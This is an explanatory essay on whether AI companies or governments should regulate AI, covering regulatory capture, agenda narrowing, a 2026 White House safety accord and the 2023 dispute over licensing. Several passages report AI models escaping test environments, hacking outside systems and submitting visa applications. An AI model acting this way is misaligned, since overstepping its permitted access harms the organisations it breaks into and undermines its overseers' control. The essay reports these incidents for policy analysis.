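# AI self-regulation or government regulation: regulatory capture and the narrowing of the policy agenda

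## What self-regulation, capture and agenda narrowing mean

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) means making and enforcing rules about how organisations build, sell and use AI systems. Such rules may set the tests a system must pass before release, limit the personal data a company can use to train it, or ban software that marks down women when ranking job applicants. Companies write some of these rules and governments write others, and people disagree about which should write more. Others would give much of the work to an industry body supervised by a government agency.

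Self-regulation means that an industry's companies write, apply and enforce rules that have no legal force. Its supporters usually argue that AI changes faster than legislatures can act and that AI developers understand the technology best. Supporters of binding law reply that a company can drop its own rule as soon as following it costs money.

People in this debate worry about regulatory capture and agenda narrowing. Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or another special interest, at the public's expense. Agenda narrowing means that policymakers treat fewer questions as open for decision. Critics who worry about it think that privacy and fairness take up the available attention, while few policymakers discuss the concentration of power (economic, political or technical control gathering in a few hands) or long-run risk (large and lasting harm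 from advanced AI, including people losing control of it).

### From company policy to statute

In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science, writes that every regulation has a regulator who makes the rule, a target who must follow it, a command, and consequences for obeying or disobeying. On this account, self-regulation differs from government regulation only in who the regulator is. An industry body can impose rigid technical requirements, and a government can leave a company almost free to choose its methods, so self-regulation is not necessarily more lenient. However, Coglianese adds that businesses have the most flexibility when the industry is the regulator.

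*The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, an OECD working paper by King, Cohen and colleagues, places regulatory options on a range from command-and-control regulation to self-regulation. Co-regulation, in which public and private bodies share the work of regulating, falls between them. Four points on that range matter most for AI.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
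|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Its own staff, or an auditor it hires | The company, which can discipline staff or hold back a product |
| Industry code | A trade association or a group of companies | The association, or each member reporting on itself | The association, usually by criticism or expulsion |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | A private industry body, under a government agency's oversight | The body's inspectors, while the agency watches the body | The body, with legal force behind its penalties; the agency can step in |
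| Statute with a public regulator | The legislature, with an agency filling in the detail | The agency | The agency and the courts |

A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, might publish a policy on the tests its models must pass. If it publicly promises to follow the policy, it has made a voluntary commitment. No law obliges it to keep the promise, although it may still be liable under consumer protection law if it deceives its customers. The rules of a self-regulatory organization (SRO), by contrast, legally bind its members. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

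Real arrangements often mix the rows. For example, a statute can require each company to write its own safety plan and let a public agency punish companies that ignore their plans. The legislature wrote the duty to have a plan, but the company wrote nearly every rule that affects its engineers. Arguments about whether a law is self-regulation tend to be more productive when people say which of the three jobs they mean.

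### Regulatory capture

The modern idea of capture owes most to the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can coerce people, which no company can lawfully do, and industries want to use that power. Stigler listed four things they seek: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), and price-fixing.

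Control of entry is often worth more to an industry than cash. By Stigler's figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining. Stigler argued that voters tolerate such policies because deciding each question by ballot is burdensome. They give representatives wide discretion instead, which leaves small, organised groups room to influence policy.

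Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. Limits were looser in states with many farm trucks, better roads, or railways that mostly carried freight over long distances, where trucks competed poorly. Those three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana tied the limit directly to whether a truck competed with trains. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more.

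Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now identify it with the idea. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives its famous line as the main example. Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them rare.

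*Regulatory Capture* (2006), by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, reviews the theory and evidence on capture. Its broad definition covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses this definition in discussing technology companies. The definition is useful for collecting cases but much too broad for an accusation, since it would include a charity that persuades a ministry to fund wheelchair ramps.

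### How an industry influences its regulator

Lobbying is the most visible channel of capture. Companies and trade associations meet officials, comment on proposed rules and contribute to election campaigns. The legislators they support can then pressure an agency through oversight committees. Lobbying can also work by threat. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but backs off because the industry threatens political or legal retaliation.

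The revolving door is the movement of people between an agency and the companies it regulates. An official who hopes for a well-paid job in the industry has a reason to regulate it leniently. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, notes that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Kwak thinks these moves matter even when no official is seeking an industry job, because where they are normal, regulators and lobbyists are more or less the same people at different points in their careers, and so they trust each other.

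Regulators also depend on industry for information, because companies hold most of the facts about the products that regulators oversee. *Law Proofing the Future* describes this problem for AI, where lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have the expertise but also a stake in the answer. An industry can benefit from giving regulators too much information as well as too little. American agencies must consider all submissions, and Kwak cites work by Wendy Wagner on interest groups that exploit this duty by flooding an agency with complex material.

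Shared outlook, or cultural capture, is harder to define. In *Cultural capture among regulators*, Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025) reviewed 39 works on it and defined it as social and psychological processes that bring regulators' beliefs and behaviour into line with those of the companies they regulate, and marginalise other viewpoints. It can happen without any payment. Kwak describes three routes: regulators more readily accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, from people of higher status, and from people in their social networks.

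The support for this comes mostly from experiments in which little was at stake. In one, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. In another, experimenters gave some players a "star", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other players then offered the star holders more money in a bargaining game. Applying these results to bank supervision is an inference, and Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a particular policy. There are also suggestive anecdotes. In 2010, staff setting up a new American consumer finance agency visited a large financial institution. When an executive there mistook an employee of the institution's government regulator for one of the visiting staff, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

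Not all regulators come to favor the industry they regulate. People who join an environmental agency probably hold strong views about protecting the environment, and Kwak suggests that this helps explain why observers often cite the US Environmental Protection Agency as an agency that industry has not captured.

### A test for capture

An industry can use all of these channels without capturing anyone. CERIS's *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2021) treats contact between regulators and companies as normal, because sensible rules need industry input, and reserves "capture" for disproportionate influence. Some lobbying improves the rules. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai builds a formal model in which an industry can pay for activity that only shifts an official's preferences, or for activity that also produces useful information. The industry may produce more information when it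 has a chance of winning the official over, so a regulator who can't be swayed may end up less informed.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for three pieces of evidence before anyone claims capture:

- a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning a stated view of what would serve the public that argument or evidence could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
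- action by the industry, with the intent to cause the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry gained from a rule is not enough to show capture. Stigler held that one could deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. Carpenter and Moss object that a benefit to industry may be a mistake, a coincidence or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation moves income around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

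Evidence of motive does not prove capture either. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created America's new railway commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railways' views and shield them from hostile legislation. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have long quoted as proof of early capture, shows only that one interested observer expected it.

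Kwak's main example shows how demanding the test is. In the 1990s a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank, alleging that its late fees broke state law. During the case the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest", which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its credit card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. This is an instance of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The industry clearly gained, but a defender of the rule can argue that sparing banks fifty sets of fee limits makes credit cheaper for everyone, and the regulator may have read the statute that way. Although Kwak thinks the regulators' policies contributed to a financial crisis, he concludes that one cannot say without qualification that the financial sector had captured them.

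Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high standard may miss real cases. They accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. The standard probably misses cultural capture most often, because that is where the industry's intent leaves the fewest traces. When a claim of capture fails the test, it is unproven, but the regulator may still be captured.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced the regulation. Capture can also either add rules or weaken them. Stigler worried about industries that acquire rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for industries that get rules weakened or left unenforced,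 which they regard as the more typical complaint of recent decades. Evidence of capture is therefore not automatically an argument for less regulation.

### Agenda power

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people also exercise power when they keep a question from coming up for decision. A group can do this by influencing a community's values or political procedures until only "safe" issues reach a vote. Bachrach and Baratz called this nondecision-making. They thought Robert Dahl and others missed half the subject by studying only actual decisions and asking who got their way. A textbook from SLCC Pressbooks explains that anyone can observe the outcomes of such decisions, but that Dahl's method draws attention to the obvious.

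A law on biased hiring software might require suppliers to test whether their products reject women or older applicants at unusually high rates, publish the results and fix any problems they find. This would help applicants. But if one supplier screens candidates for most of a country's large employers, it can charge what it likes, and a person whom its software scores badly may be rejected by all of them, even if the software is perfectly fair between men and women. The law would not reduce that market power. Someone who studied only the vote on the law would record a defeat for the supplier, which now has to pay for tests. Bachrach and Baratz would ask why nobody put the supplier's market position to a vote.

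The supplier may have lobbied to keep the bill to discrimination, legislators may have assumed that "AI ethics" means bias, or the committee may have had no authority over competition, which another agency was already handling well. Only the supplier's lobbying would be a candidate for capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticised Bachrach and Baratz for using terms that do not separate covert control from a more general bias in the system, and so give little help to anyone studying a real case. The criticism is fair, because it is easier to notice that a question is missing than to explain why. Crowding out is the further claim that passing the bias law reduced the attention that market power would otherwise have received.

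*Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023), however, connects capture theory to this work on the faces of power through an ethnographic study of digital trade provisions in international agreements. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about capture in AI policy. Agenda-setting was the channel of industry influence that came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews.

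### The United States and the European Union in December 2026

The United States has a patchwork of companies' own policies, the White House accord of September 2026 and state laws, while bills for a federal AI statute are before Congress. Federal agencies also use older powers. "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the two frontier developers for possible consumer protection violations. The European Union has a general statute, the AI Act, with public regulators and fines, but parts of it do not apply yet. Its ban on apps that generate fake nude images of people took effect this month ("AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying", European Commission, December 2026). The duties for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, will start only in December 2027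 and August 2028, under an amendment described in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

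## The case for letting AI companies regulate themselves

The United States leaves most decisions about AI safety to the companies that build AI, and the federal government defends this as a policy. When six companies signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump's reasons were growth and rivalry with China. He promised never to stifle a technology that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, said there is no second place in the race with China, and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" by the companies (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

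Growth and rivalry are reasons for light rules, no matter who writes them. The case for having companies write the rules also requires an argument about competence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has published much of that argument.

### Expertise and speed

Cato's Kevin Frazier accepts that AI poses real risks, including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. But Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate these risks, and that nobody has yet written the textbook on AI policy. A developer's engineers know how they trained a model and what it did in testing, and they can read the logs when something goes wrong. An agency that wanted to repeat this work would have to compete for the same few specialists with companies that pay far more. Frazier sees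 the appeal of a system in which technical experts run the evaluations, without trying to "reproduce the labs' expertise inside a conventional federal agency".

Companies can also change their rules faster than governments can. A developer that discovers a new kind of failure can add a test for it within days. A legislature has to draft and pass a bill, and an agency may then spend a year or more writing the detailed rules. Frazier thinks that technical standards can change continuously and that regulation should keep pace with developers' release cycles.

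Companies can also undo mistakes more easily for the same reason. A legislature that wrote an AI safety law in 2023 might reasonably have focused on what chatbots write. By the summer of 2026, one of the most pressing problems was models that broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. A company can drop a test that no longer matters, while a test required by statute stays mandatory until legislators change the law. Supporters of self-regulation can also point to the European Union, which passed its AI Act in 2024 and then had to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor whom Rugaber and colleagues quote on the accord, says that innovation includes making models safer as well as more capable.

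Finally, a company can apply its policy in every country where it operates, while a national law usually covers fewer places. This matters because AI incidents cross borders. OpenAI's recent incidents compromised the technology company Hugging Face and a range of institutions worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. The advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because a company may find it cheaper to build one product that meets the strictest country's rules, which effectively extends that country's law abroad.

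Even Frazier wants a federal agency to make or promptly review any decision that would punish an AI company, force it to disclose information or stop it releasing a model. He would let competing private evaluators, overseen by federal agencies that know the relevant field, develop standards, test models and audit companies. He opposes a single supervised industry body, partly because he expects it to gradually come under federal control.

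That is a sensible place to draw the line, because expertise is a better reason to let companies run the tests than to let them decide how to act on the results. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If that report is right, people inside the company knew enough to raise the alarm, but their knowledge didn't determine what the company did. The argument from speed has a similar problem, because a company can weaken its own rules as quickly as it can strengthen them.

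### Why a company would bind itself

A company needs a reason to follow its own safety rules, because doing so means paying for tests, delaying products and sometimes giving up sales to a less careful rival.

Executives usually give reputation as the reason. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Investors, like customers, care about reputation. Basu notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions.

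Reputation restrains AI companies best when customers can tell a careful company from a careless one, but at the moment they mostly have to take the company's word. Reputation also works better against harm to customers than against harm to others. An organisation that an AI agent hacks may never have bought anything from the agent's developer, and so may have no business to take elsewhere.

Strangers harmed by an AI model can sue its developer, however. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, a court may ask whether the developer took reasonable care, and a record of thorough testing will make that easier to show. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to adopt good practices before any legislature requires them. The strength of that reason depends on how often they would have to pay damages. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society,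 told Rugaber and colleagues that the American people now bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions, and called for robust legal liability as well as regulation.

Insurance can turn the risk of a lawsuit into a regular bill. An insurer wants to know how likely a payout is, so it may require tests or charge more to companies that skip them, much as fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers. This market is young. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a new joint offering from an American accountants' body and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. But insurers only worry about losses they might have to cover. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, a $50 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $50 million one.

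### The threat of law

A company may also regulate itself to prevent a law that would be worse for it. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how companies can do this by improving their conduct before a law is passed.

Suppose a proposed law would cost a company $100 million and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so the company's expected cost is $40 million. A pledge that removed the threat completely would be worth making if it cost less than $40 million. A pledge that only cut the chance of a law from 40 to 10 per cent would be worth about $30 million. In general, the company should be willing to spend up to roughly the cost of the law multiplied by the fall in its probability.

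The threat of a law can therefore produce real effort. If the law would cost a company $100 million, the company will spend up to $80 million to prevent it when the chance of passage is 80 per cent, but no more than $5 million when the chance is 5 per cent. It will spend the full $100 million only if the law is otherwise certain to pass. It will also look for the cheapest pledge that will prevent the law.

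How much a company must spend to head off a law depends on the people who want the law. In the model, campaigning is costly, and campaigners have less to gain if the company has already improved. Suppose the law is worth $150 million to the public, and a campaign for it would cost $30 million and have a 40 per cent chance of success. The campaign's expected benefit is $60 million, so it is worth running. If the company first takes voluntary steps worth $75 million to the public, a law could add only another $75 million. The campaign's expected benefit falls to $30 million, which only covers its cost, so the campaigners have no reason to go ahead.

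If those steps cost the company $35 million, both sides do better than they would by fighting. The company saves $5 million in expected costs. The public gets $75 million for certain, instead of the $30 million it could expect from the campaign after costs. That is still only half of what the law would have delivered.

The company can also pledge less when campaigning is more expensive. If the campaign would cost $50 million, voluntary steps worth $25 million are enough to deter it. If it would cost more than $60 million, nobody would campaign even if the company pledged nothing.

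Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for the first half of this story in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more when conservation groups had more members. Membership is an imperfect measure of the threat of law, since environmentally minded residents may also pressure factories directly.

In the model, the company improves its conduct before the campaigners decide what to do, whereas an AI company's voluntary commitment is a promise about the future. If the commitment persuades legislators to drop a bill and the company later abandons it, the public gets neither the law nor the promised conduct. Each large developer is also tempted to free-ride, because all of them benefit when a bill fails, even those that left the expensive work of making it look unnecessary to others. That is one reason to get them to sign the same document.

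### The White House accord of September 2026

In September 2026 the threat was more than hypothetical. AI companies had disclosed a run of incidents in which their models hacked outside systems, and Trump had suggested that the government would watch the industry closely through the Department of Justice. Two weeks or so later, the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The signatories were:

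- Dario Amodei, for Anthropic;
- Sundar Pichai, for Google;
- Mark Zuckerberg, for Meta;
- Jensen Huang, for Nvidia;
- Greg Brockman, for OpenAI;
- Elon Musk, for SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI.

Trump signed too. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories.

The accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks on frontier models:

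1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
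4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety.

This structure resembles the way large American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. But listed companies must also publish their audited accounts, a public body inspects their auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish fraud. The accord does not require anyone to publish the audits, provides for no public inspection of the auditors, and sets no penalty and names no enforcer for companies that break it. It requires problems to be reported to a company's board, but no further. Trump called the accord "morally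 binding".

The accord is also less closely tied to future law than its predecessor. AI companies made pledges to the Biden administration in 2023 and kept them unevenly. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended those pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The 2026 text says only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps".

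Rugaber and colleagues, Mascellino and Basu all report who signed the accord, but none of them reports whether the companies or the government drafted it, so it would be premature to call it industry-drafted. The companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. That fits the prediction that companies will offer the least demanding pledge that works, although it would also be natural for officials to start from measures they knew were feasible. The accord is only one page long, so most of the detail will be in the standards beneath it, which the companies will write together.

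Supporters of light regulation welcomed the accord, with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Cato's Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard but says it leaves other questions unanswered. "Joint Commitment" is another name for the accord. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

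The most specific objection is that each company hires its own auditors. Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks, and still keep its promise. Customers might then read a favourable report on a few controls as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the gap is real. An experiment in India found that pollution auditors reported more accurately when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them.

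A defender of the accord might reply that letting companies choose their evaluator is useful this early, when nobody knows the best way to audit a frontier model. Frazier argues that competition between evaluators could produce better tests and make everyone less dependent on one organisation's assumptions. He also says that stopping companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator would require a common federal minimum standard, cross-audits, and public measures of how well each evaluator performs. The accord currently contains none of these safeguards.

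### What the task force and the companies have done since

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Clayton has experience supervising an industry body because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission.

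According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and Michael began work on a system through which companies will warn the government of hacks and other incidents. The White House said the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

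That warning has some force, because Ferguson's commission can sue companies under consumer protection law. But Trump had also promised, on the day of the accord, not to limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. If the companies believe him, the threat model predicts that they will do less to regulate themselves. Congress and the state legislatures can still threaten to regulate them.

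The accord itself had no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
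| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that those controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

Supporters of self-regulation can fairly call this quick. If the companies meet these dates, they will have gone from a one-page promise to auditors and minimum standards in about four months, which few legislatures could match. But the dates are as voluntary as the accord, and the last one is worded more weakly than the rest. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

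The minimum standards may matter more than the auditors, since auditors need something to audit against. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that he thinks self-regulation can work, but that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves by that definition. He expects that the companies, if left alone, would measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and how controllable it is. Civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information. He suggests that these groups nominate an organisation to tell the companies which harms the groups consider the worst, and that a national laboratory help decide what to measure.

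As of 6 December none of the deadlines had arrived, so it is too early to know whether the companies will meet them. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that hires its auditor on 31 December could wait until 2028 for the first report without breaking its commitment.

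## The argument that government regulation protects the largest companies

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would help the companies it targets. Large developers can afford lawyers, tests and auditors that new rivals may be unable to pay for, so strict rules could leave the large developers with less competition. People can accept this argument even if they think AI is dangerous, and it gives those who distrust big technology companies a reason to oppose regulation.

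### How a fixed cost favours a large company

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, so it is about the same for companies of any size. A developer has to write one safety plan and pay for one audit whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

A rule that costs every AI company $5 million a year would use up half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million, but only 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion. If both companies had profit margins of 20 per cent before the rule, the start-up's $2 million profit would become a $3 million loss, while the large company would still make $9.995 billion.

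The large company may even gain from the rule. At the same profit margin, it needs $25 million in extra sales to recover the $5 million. If the rule puts three such start-ups out of business and their customers move to the large company, it gains $30 million in sales and ends up $1 million ahead. It gains more if it was already running the required tests, because then the rule costs it nothing.

Delay can have a similar effect. If a start-up has $12 million in the bank and spends $1 million a month, a six-month wait for a licence uses up half its money. A large company can keep selling its older models while it waits. David Sacks, the investor who has advised Trump on AI, warned of long queues for approval if America created "a DMV for AI", as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. (The DMV is the state office that licenses drivers.)

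Other rules do not favour large companies in this way. A fee of 1 per cent of revenue would cost the start-up $100,000 and the large company $500 million. The argument therefore applies to rules with high fixed costs or long delays. Someone who uses it against a particular bill needs to show that the bill would impose such costs or delays on new companies.

### Why a regulator might write such a rule

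Regulators depend on companies for information, and hiring more specialists would only partly change that. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson points out that even a specialist outside a company won't know how its customers behave or how its engineers weigh competing aims. Companies that advise regulators often recommend their own internal practices as "best practices", which rivals with less money or a different technical design may find hard to follow.

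Using regulation to protect established producers is an old tactic. The economist Bruce Yandle notes in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that London's weavers obtained a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match the London standard.

Dickinson's main modern example is California's privacy law of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer, and relied partly on wording and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. Industry groups tried to shape the bill rather than defeat it. A 2019 assessment for the state's attorney general forecast that small companies would bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

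Dickinson also accepts that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights over their data, and doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. So the law is a poor illustration of the conclusion that the only alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be", since Google would presumably have preferred not to give people those rights.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. *Law Proofing the Future*, citing Metcalf, gives three reasons to expect it: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These reasons do not show that capture has happened.

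### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Yandle took a government job reviewing the costs of proposed regulations. He expected industry to welcome the help, but companies did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared that the economists would get rid of those rules.

Yandle's explanation takes its name from two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers profit from them.

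Regulators have their own reasons to accept rules that protect large companies. Yandle argues that they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, since these are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. But a uniform rule with a high fixed cost hurts small companies most.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory to AI and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. One could equally apply it to opponents of regulation. Some researchers sincerely believe that freely available AI models are good for science and liberty, and they argue against licences alongside investors who would make more money without them. Nearly any policy worth debating has both kinds of supporter, so finding a bootlegger among them doesn't help much in judging whether the policy is good.

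The bootleggers and Baptists theory is more useful for working out what a company wants from a rule. Baptists would welcome the arrest of bootleggers, which the bootleggers would oppose. In AI, someone who worries about catastrophes will usually want a safety rule to bind the most capable developers most tightly, while a company that wants protection from new rivals will want the rule to bind those rivals too. The details of a proposal are therefore better evidence of its purpose than its supporters' speeches.

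### The 2023 dispute over licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate the industry. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Altman made three proposals:

- a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away;
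- safety tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control;
- audits by independent experts.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, asked at the same hearing for a safety review like the one for new medicines. If Altman was a "bootlegger", who supports regulation because he would profit from it, Marcus would be a "Baptist", who supports it on principle.

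Some of the exchanges fit the suspicion that regulation would protect the largest companies. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new system, Altman offered to send recommendations, which would have let his company help choose its own regulator. When Senator Cory Booker asked how concentrated the industry was, Altman saw dangers in having few leading developers but also benefits, because the government would have fewer to watch.

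But Altman also said that a new law should not hold back start-ups, individual researchers or open-source projects. The licences would apply only above a threshold, which the government could set by computing power or, as Altman preferred, by what a model can do. Not all the large companies at the hearing wanted licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular high-risk uses of AI, and did not want the creation of a new agency to slow down existing ones.

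A threshold only partly answers the suspicion that regulation protects the largest companies. The main threat to OpenAI's most advanced models was a company about to build an equally capable one, rather than a ten-person start-up, and that company would have needed a licence. But it would also have needed a great deal of money. If training the model cost $100 million, another $5 million for compliance would have added 5 per cent. A slow or biased licensing office would have been a bigger obstacle than the cost of compliance.

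Developers of open-weight models had a different complaint. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or modify it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that such developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and can't guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, since users can remove them cheaply. If a licence required either, an open-weight developer couldn't comply however much it spent, and would have to stop publishing weights.

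In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was itself one of the largest companies in the world and was publishing the weights of its main models, so the dispute was partly between rich companies with different business models.

Two years later Altman had changed position. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft's president and the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD also wanted a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. If OpenAI had wanted licences mainly to keep out rivals, it had a reason to keep asking for them. But Washington had become much less friendly to regulation by then, so OpenAI might have dropped the request as hopeless whatever its original motive.

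### Sacks and Anthropic

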